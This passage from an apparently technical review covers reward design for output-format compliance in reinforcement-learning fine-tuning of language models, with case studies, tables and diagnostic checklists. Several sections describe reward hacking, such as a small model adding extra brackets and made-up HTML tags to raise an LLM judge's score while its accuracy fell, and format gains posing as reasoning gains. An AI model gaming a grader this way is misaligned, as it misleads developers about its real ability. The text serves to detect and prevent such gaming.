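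| Reward in training | FinQA (finance) | HotPotQA (several documents) | MuSiQue (several steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 18.7% | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| Last answer block | 46.9% | 63.9% | 57.3% |

The looser reward did worse with a smaller Gemma model, which scored 43.0 per cent on MuSiQue, compared with 54.5 per cent under the strict reward, although each figure comes from a single run. A looser check also accepts outputs that a later program may be unable to read, so the designer may have to tighten it once the model passes regularly.

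The prompt matters too. When Lin and Ie removed all task and format instructions, ordinary GRPO scored zero with every model on every benchmark. The smallest model gave no right answers at the start, even under the looser check.

### Teaching the format before reinforcement learning

The most common remedy is a short period of supervised training on examples in the required format. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trains models to formulate planning and scheduling problems, used 1,410 checked examples and 25 updates before GRPO. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) ends supervised training once 95 per cent of outputs on a small test set are valid. During reinforcement learning, it then adds 0.5 to the reward for a valid format or subtracts 0.5 for an invalid one.

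If only one part of the output tends to fail, the designer can give that part more weight in training. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) trains a model to request enlarged sections of an image. Multiplying the weight on the tool-call turn by five raised the share of parseable calls from 89.83 to 100 per cent. Skipping supervised training reduced the model's accuracy.

Supervised training takes time and needs good examples, because the model also learns any mistakes in them. Lin and Ie show the effect of such mistakes with a method that multiplies each prompt's reinforcement-learning gradient by s^(−c). Setting c to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and setting it to 1 gives the fast growth of likelihood training. A model with 0.6 billion parameters escaped the cold start only when c was 0.75 or more. When they replaced 20 per cent of the training answers with wrong ones, accuracy on FinQA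 fell from 21.9 to 15.6 per cent with c at 1, but only from 30.5 to 29.6 per cent with c at 0.75.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information, found that about half the papers it covered skipped supervised training. The papers that used it reported steadier early training and faster learning, but how long this stage should last is still an open question, according to the survey.

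An alternative is preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output in each pair relative to the rejected one. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) uses DPO to teach the format to a model that reasons about images, then adds a format reward of 0.5 to the accuracy reward during GRPO. Preference training can also teach the model unintended differences that consistently separate the preferred outputs from the rejected ones.

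### Partial credit, then a gate

A designer can also keep the starting model and make the reward less strict. A floor for valid outputs helps only when a group contains at least one valid output. With a pass rate of 5 per cent, that happens in 34 per cent of groups of eight. Partial credit for parts of the format provides a signal in more groups. Suppose a format has four required parts and each appears independently in 47 per cent of outputs. Only 5 per cent of outputs contain all four, but in more than 99 per cent of groups of eight, some outputs contain more parts than others.

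Clay and colleagues tested partial credit by scoring each output by the number of character edits separating it from the film quotation. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation in nearly 50 per cent of outputs, up from 10 per cent with the all-or-nothing reward. But when the model had already been trained on supervised examples, partial credit gave a worse final result than the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a close approximation earned most of the points. On the maths problem, credit for five intermediate results raised the success rate to 92.2 per cent. This required a detailed marking scheme for a single problem, and writing one for every problem in a large dataset would take a lot of work.

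Partial credit is therefore most useful early in training and can hold the model back later. As with any reward floor, the model can also learn to aim for it on hard problems instead of the full reward.

A penalty can turn into a gate in the same gradual way. Let valid outputs earn q, and let invalid outputs earn

(1 − t)(q − λ)

where t rises from 0 to 1 during training. With λ at 0.2, a right answer in the wrong format earns 0.8 when t is 0, 0.4 when t is 0.5, and nothing when t is 1. The designer could start raising t when half the outputs pass and finish when 90 per cent do. In the first table, a full gate at those pass rates would leave 57 to 80 per cent of groups with a reward.

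Verma similarly recommends a graded correctness gate early in training and a hard one once the model sometimes succeeds. The drawback is that early updates reinforce some right answers in the wrong format.

### A separate loss for the format tokens

Some formats depend on a few fixed tokens, which the designer can train directly instead of rewarding. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, do this for a model that must write a start token, its reasoning, an end token and then its answer. Alongside the reinforcement-learning objective, they minimize

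−log π(start | question) − log π(end | question, start, reasoning)

This loss provides a gradient even if the model never produces the tokens, because the trainer supplies them. It therefore has the same advantage as supervised training when the tokens have low probability, but it doesn't need examples of good reasoning. When an output reaches the length limit without an end token, the trainer adds one so that the output can still contribute to the update.

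The method works only when the designer knows in advance which tokens are needed and where they belong, so it can't teach a model to fill in a JSON object correctly. An empty reasoning block also satisfies the loss, since it contains both tokens. Wang and colleagues guard against this through the reward, which measures how much the reasoning raises the probability of the reference answer and is zero unless the reasoning does better than an empty block.

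### Discarding groups that mostly fail

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the check to whole groups. One of its tasks is to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. The reward measures how probable the reference revision becomes after the model's reasoning, so rewards can differ even within a group of poor answers. In some groups no answer revised the paragraph, yet GRPO still gave some of the answers positive advantages.

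Their method, DRO, has a language model write a short list of yes/no criteria for each prompt. The trainer discards a group unless it passes two tests:

1. At least one rollout satisfies each criterion.
2. Each rollout in the top quarter by reward satisfies at least 60 per cent of the criteria.

The prompt stays in the training set, so the model can try it again later. The filter rejected 19.6 per cent of groups on the revision task and 10.4 per cent on medical questions. It raised the trained model's win rate against the original model's answers from 57.8 to 61.6 per cent on revision and from 54.2 to 56.1 per cent on medicine. Xu and colleagues also tried adding the criteria to the reward as a graded score, but that did worse on both tasks, and the revision model again stopped making changes.

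The filter prevents misleading updates, but it doesn't teach a model to pass the check. If 5 per cent of outputs are valid and each group of eight must contain at least one valid output, the trainer discards 66 per cent of groups. Requiring two valid outputs raises that share to 94 per cent. In the groups that remain, an invalid output can still earn a high reward. The method therefore suits a model that already meets most of the requirements.

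### CantoneseLLM v2

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a model that failed a format check and recovered. The researchers adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese.

The problem began in supervised training, when the developers removed the reasoning from 25 per cent of the 8B model's examples so that it could work both with and without reasoning. Those examples kept an empty pair of reasoning tags, which the model learned to copy. When the developers then sampled four outputs for each of 60,850 prompts, the 8B model gave no reasoning in 64.5 per cent of outputs, compared with 13.2 per cent for the larger model, whose examples had kept their reasoning.

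The empty blocks came from the tuning data. Reinforcement learning had not started, so there was no gate for the model to exploit. The problem did not show in the loss on held-out examples, which fell smoothly, so Verma recommends checking what a model writes on its own after supervised training.

The developers next used DPO. They sampled four outputs per prompt from the model, and another language model scored them. In 88.1 per cent of the 8B model's training pairs, only one of the two outputs had a reasoning block. After DPO, the model filled the block on all eight test prompts, and its benchmark average regained about half of what it had lost. But the selection rule also required the preferred output to have a longer final answer. When a benchmark asked for only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, 99 per cent of responses complied before supervised training, 70 per cent after it,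 and 10 per cent after DPO.

Reinforcement learning then used the reward

m × g × (0.5 × task score + 0.5 × auxiliary score)

The format gate g is 1 only if the output starts with exactly one non-empty reasoning block. It also rejects placeholders such as "none", "null" and "no reasoning". The auxiliary score covers the length of the reasoning and the response, and the use of words that indicate reasoning steps.

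The multiplier m depends on language and script. For a Cantonese prompt, the language part is 1 for Cantonese, 0.1 for Mandarin-style written Chinese and 0 for text mainly in the Latin alphabet. The script part falls from 1 to 0 as the share of simplified characters rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues used a language multiplier because language would have made up only an eighth of the total reward if added as another auxiliary term. With full marks on everything else, a correct answer in written Chinese would then have earned 0.875 and a wrong answer in Cantonese 0.5. With the multiplier, the correct answer in written Chinese earns 0.1 and the wrong answer in Cantonese still earns 0.5.

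A wrong answer can therefore earn up to half the maximum reward, so the gate has a large, graded floor. This probably helped early training. The first stage used grade-school maths, and rewards varied within every group of 16 for the first 50 steps. A second stage covered six kinds of task, including maths, programming and following instructions.

The table shows the average benchmark score and the average length of the reasoning on the eight test prompts.

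| Stage | 8B score | 8B reasoning tokens | 30B score | 30B reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervised training | 69.51 | 468 | 74.36 | 1,442 |
| After supervised training | 48.99 | 26 | 61.90 | 158 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 332 | 64.17 | 322 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.80 | 232 | 73.16 | 155 |

The larger model recovered nearly all its lost performance, while the smaller one remained 6.71 points below its earlier score. Both could now reason in Cantonese. Some of the recovery may have come from following the benchmark's answer format more closely, because the benchmark's parser had been marking readable answers wrong. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, took 1,697 GPU-hours across the two models, plus about 775 for failed attempts, compared with 283 for supervised training and DPO together.

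The developers ran each stage once and didn't compare the gate with a penalty. They also introduced the gate only after DPO had restored the reasoning block, so the experiment doesn't show how the gate would handle a cold start. The gate might have worked on the 8B model without DPO. With 35.5 per cent of outputs containing reasoning, more than 99.9 per cent of groups of 16 would include at least one such output if the failures were spread evenly across prompts. If the failures were concentrated on certain prompts, few outputs for those prompts would have passed the gate.

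## Signs of trouble during a training run

The total reward can rise because the model does the task better, because more of its outputs pass the check, or because it has learned to fool the check or the grader. To tell these apart, a developer has to record each part of the reward separately, along with measurements the reward doesn't use.

### What to record

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it helps to detect |
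|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of rollouts with v = 1 | Gains that come from format |
| Task score of valid outputs | Mean q where v = 1 | Real progress, or its absence |
| Task score of invalid outputs | Mean q where v = 0, using a lenient parser | Violations that pay, or good answers wrongly rejected |
| Zero-variance groups | Share of groups with identical rewards | Prompts that teach nothing |
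| Output length | Median, share at the limit, and tokens after the answer | Padding and cut-off outputs |
| Held-out accuracy | Unseen prompts, graded by separate code | Gaming of the reward |

A lenient parser looks for the answer wherever the model may have put it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes one for Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks. The starting model often wrote its answers in a form that the verifier couldn't read. The researchers clarified the prompts and wrote a parser that looks for answer tags, then a box, then other forms, and stops at the first success.

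The held-out grader needs separate code because a trick that fools the reward's parser will fool any copy of it. A language model can serve as the held-out grader. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that some model-based graders trained for higher accuracy were easier to game when they supplied the reward. This is less of a danger when the policy never trains on the grader's scores.

The held-out set also has to be large enough. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on 50 prompts and 4 on 500.

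Verma recommends saving each rollout's full text, component scores and parser version, so that a developer can rescore old outputs after changing the code. In Verma's experience, most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. One sign is that the standard deviation of rewards falls towards zero.

### A reward that rises from 0.40 to 0.55

Suppose a run uses a gate with right-or-wrong task scores, and the developer compares 1,000 rollouts from step 100 with 1,000 from step 300.

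| | Step 100 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Valid outputs | 640 | 880 |
| Right answers among them | 400 (62.5%) | 550 (62.5%) |
| Invalid outputs | 360 | 120 |
| Right answers among them, lenient parser | 225 (62.5%) | 75 (62.5%) |
| All right answers | 625 | 625 |

The model gives 625 right answers both times, so only its formatting has improved. If the pass rate had stayed at 64 per cent, accuracy among valid outputs would have had to reach 86 per cent to raise the reward by the same amount. An additive penalty with λ = 0.625 would give these outputs the same two reward totals.

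The better formatting is still useful if another program needs the tags. But the reward will stop rising at 0.625, when every output is valid, unless the model also gets better at the task.

The score of valid outputs can mislead when the pass rate changes, because different outputs now pass. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths. The share of outputs with the required answer wrapper rose from 9.2 to 53.3 per cent, while the share that were both wrapped and right rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, so accuracy among wrapped outputs fell from about 54 to 33 per cent. Accuracy with formatting ignored changed only modestly, which shows that the fall came from the model wrapping more of its wrong answers rather than getting worse at maths.

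When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

### When better formatting looks like better reasoning

A strict parser marks a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong place. As training teaches the model where to put its answers, measured accuracy rises even if the answers stay the same. This can happen under any reward design, because the parser gates the evaluation.

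Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured the effect on GSM8K. Their strict parser accepted only a number after four hash signs. Their lenient parser used the same number if there was one, and otherwise took the last number in the text. The gain in strict accuracy then splits exactly into two parts:

strict gain = reduction in the gap between the parsers + lenient gain

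| Model | Strict accuracy before | After | Gap reduction | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 59.7 points | 4.6 points |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 26.2 points | 5.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 15.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 14.1 points | −0.2 points |

For the smallest model, about 93 per cent of the apparent improvement came from closing the gap. Rewording the prompt alone raised its strict accuracy from 11.1 to 54.4 per cent before any training. When Chang and colleagues stopped requiring the hash signs in the reward but still required a correct answer, the average strict gain over three runs fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points.

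People also judged a sample of the outputs. By their judgements, the smallest model gained 2 to 5 points in right answers, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether it had improved at all. The sample did show that the strict gain was at least 34 points larger than the real one.

Lenient parsers make mistakes too. In 67 of 500 answers to competition problems, one model put the right value in a box and a wrong value after the hash signs. In one case it calculated −50 and then reported 50. A parser that accepts either value would count these answers as right, but a program that reads the requested field would get the wrong number.

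Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found the same problem in released models. Lyu tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions from subjects other than maths. Each pair was a starting model and its successor after reinforcement learning on maths. Lyu measured an average gain of 22.5 points using parsers copied from public code, but 4.0 points on the same outputs using a single parser that could read answers in a box or in the text. Format accounted for 82 per cent of the reported gain, or 77 per cent when language models read the answers instead.

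The choice of parser could reverse the result. On 500 science questions, one pair showed a gain of 30.6 points with a parser that read only boxed answers, 9.8 with Lyu's parser, and 1.0 with one that also picked up letters in the text. With a parser that looked for a line beginning "Answer:", the same pair showed a loss of 1.8 points.

How much of the gain comes from format depends on how the starting model writes. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for only 2.1 per cent of the gain, and the starting model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu therefore recommends reporting how often the parser finds an answer in the starting model's outputs. A developer can measure this before training, and a low rate is a warning that early gains may come mostly from format.

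A high pass rate can also hide a decline in the model's ability to follow requests for other formats. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to box its answers, then asked it to use hash signs instead. The model followed that request 95 per cent of the time before training. Training lowered that rate by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and in the fifth it rose slightly. Some held-out prompts should therefore ask for a format that the reward doesn't use.

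### One small model, three rewards and three parsers

A small experiment with GRPO shows how much the judgment of a training run can depend on how it is measured. One researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a prompt that asked for answer tags. The table gives results for the three rewards in the first comparison, tested on 50 evaluation problems. Accuracy is based on the last number in each output.

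| Reward | Format before | Format after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% | 100% | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| Right number anywhere in the text | 39.0% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 33.5% |
| 0.7 × right number + 0.3 × format | 39.0% | 83.8% | 25.8% | 32.5% |

Training on format alone nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. The researcher argues that once every output passes, the rewards within each group have zero variance and nothing protects accuracy. That may explain why accuracy didn't recover, but most of the fall came earlier. By step 20, accuracy had fallen to 6.0 per cent while format compliance was still rising, at 96.8 per cent. The updates that taught the model to use the tags probably also changed its working, since GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

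An additive penalty or a gate with a floor has the same format-only effect on prompts that the model never solves.

The researcher next ran three parsers on the same 500 outputs and compared their results with a language model's reading of each final answer. The language model had agreed with 48 of 50 hand-written labels, and both disagreements came from mistakes in the labels. Of the 500 outputs, the language model found that 140, or 28 per cent, had the right answer.

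| Parser | Measured accuracy | Wrong answers counted as right | Right answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside the answer tags | 9.2% | 2 | 96 |
| Last number in the text | 26.6% | 5 | 12 |
| Right number anywhere in the text | 38.4% | 57 | 5 |

Each parser then supplied the reward for a new run. In the run rewarded for right answers inside the tags, accuracy by that measure rose from 10.0 to 27.0 per cent. Format compliance rose from 41.7 to 89.0 per cent, while accuracy based on the last number rose only from 26.5 per cent for the untrained model to 28.2 per cent, which suggests that most of the measured gain came from better formatting.

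The results also depended on how the model generated its answers. When it always chose the most probable token and a language model graded the answers, the tag-trained model scored 48 per cent, the highest of the three trained models. With ordinary sampling and grading by the last-number parser, it scored the lowest. The last-number parser was the most accurate of the three parsers, but the model trained with it scored only 32 per cent in the first test, against 46 per cent for the untrained model. The difference is seven answers out of 50 in a single run, so it is weak evidence that an accurate parser makes a poor reward.

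### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause under a gate | Likely cause under a penalty | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate near 1, accuracy flat | Few groups contain a right answer, or a floor rewards valid wrong ones | Only validity varies in most groups | Count the groups that contain both right and wrong answers |
| Reward rising, held-out accuracy falling | Outputs pass the check and fool the grader | Format points outweigh a falling task score, or outputs fool the grader | Plot v and q separately and regrade the highest-scoring outputs |
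| Steady violation rate, whatever the λ | No λ to adjust; violations fall on prompts the model can't solve | Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, or outputs hit the length limit | Sort the failures by type, then try a short run without the division |
| Pass rate falling on hard prompts only | Valid wrong answers earn nothing | Breaking the rule raises the task score by more than λ | Compare valid and invalid scores on those prompts; under a gate, try a small floor |
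| Length growing after the answer | The check ignores text after the answer | The check ignores text after the answer | Count the tokens after the answer and try a stricter rule for the ending |

A pass rate near 1 with accuracy at zero may also mean that the grader can't parse the answers, for example because the model writes them in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Rescoring with a lenient parser would show this. If the grader is working, Verma suggests reducing the weight on format to zero once 95 per cent of outputs pass. The developer should then keep watching the pass rate, because in the small experiment above, format compliance fell from 39.0 to 6.2 per cent when the reward did not include it.

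When the reward rises and held-out accuracy falls, as happened with Verma's search agent, the highest-scoring outputs often show why. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K with a small language model as the judge. Without regularization, a half-billion-parameter model learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and its judge score rose while its accuracy fell. A larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent. The gradient grew as the gaming began, so its size can serve as an early warning, although Ackermann and colleagues caution that it could miss some kinds of gaming.

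Averages can hide a decline on hard prompts. In one run on competition maths, accuracy on the easiest group of problems rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent. Grouping prompts by the starting model's accuracy reveals this kind of split, and the same grouping works for the pass rate. Outputs that hit the length limit need a separate count.

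*Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, describes a run in which the format reward rose quickly and then stuck at about 0.96, leaving a steady rate of violations. The poster suspected that groups in which every output passed gave no training signal, while the KL penalty pulled the model back towards its old format.

The theory is reasonable, but cut-off outputs, a faulty check or failures concentrated on a few prompts seem more likely. With four rollouts per prompt and a 96 per cent pass rate, about 15 per cent of groups still contain both valid and invalid outputs. Suppose a single parameter controls validity, the starting model passed 5 per cent of the time and β is 0.04. The average push towards validity is then about seven times as strong as the pull back towards the starting model. Reading a few dozen failures would distinguish between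 the three likelier causes.

If outputs are getting longer, the location of the extra text can help identify the cause. Text after the answer suggests a gap in the check, like the one that led to the garbled endings in *Ring-Zero*. Longer reasoning with no gain in accuracy may come from the training loss instead. Verma found that averaging the loss over all tokens favoured long correct answers, and fixed this by averaging within each output first.

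Format errors that appear only in evaluation suggest that its set-up differs from training. Verma traces them to evaluation code that wraps the prompt in a different chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Running training and evaluation prompts through the same template code is a quick test.
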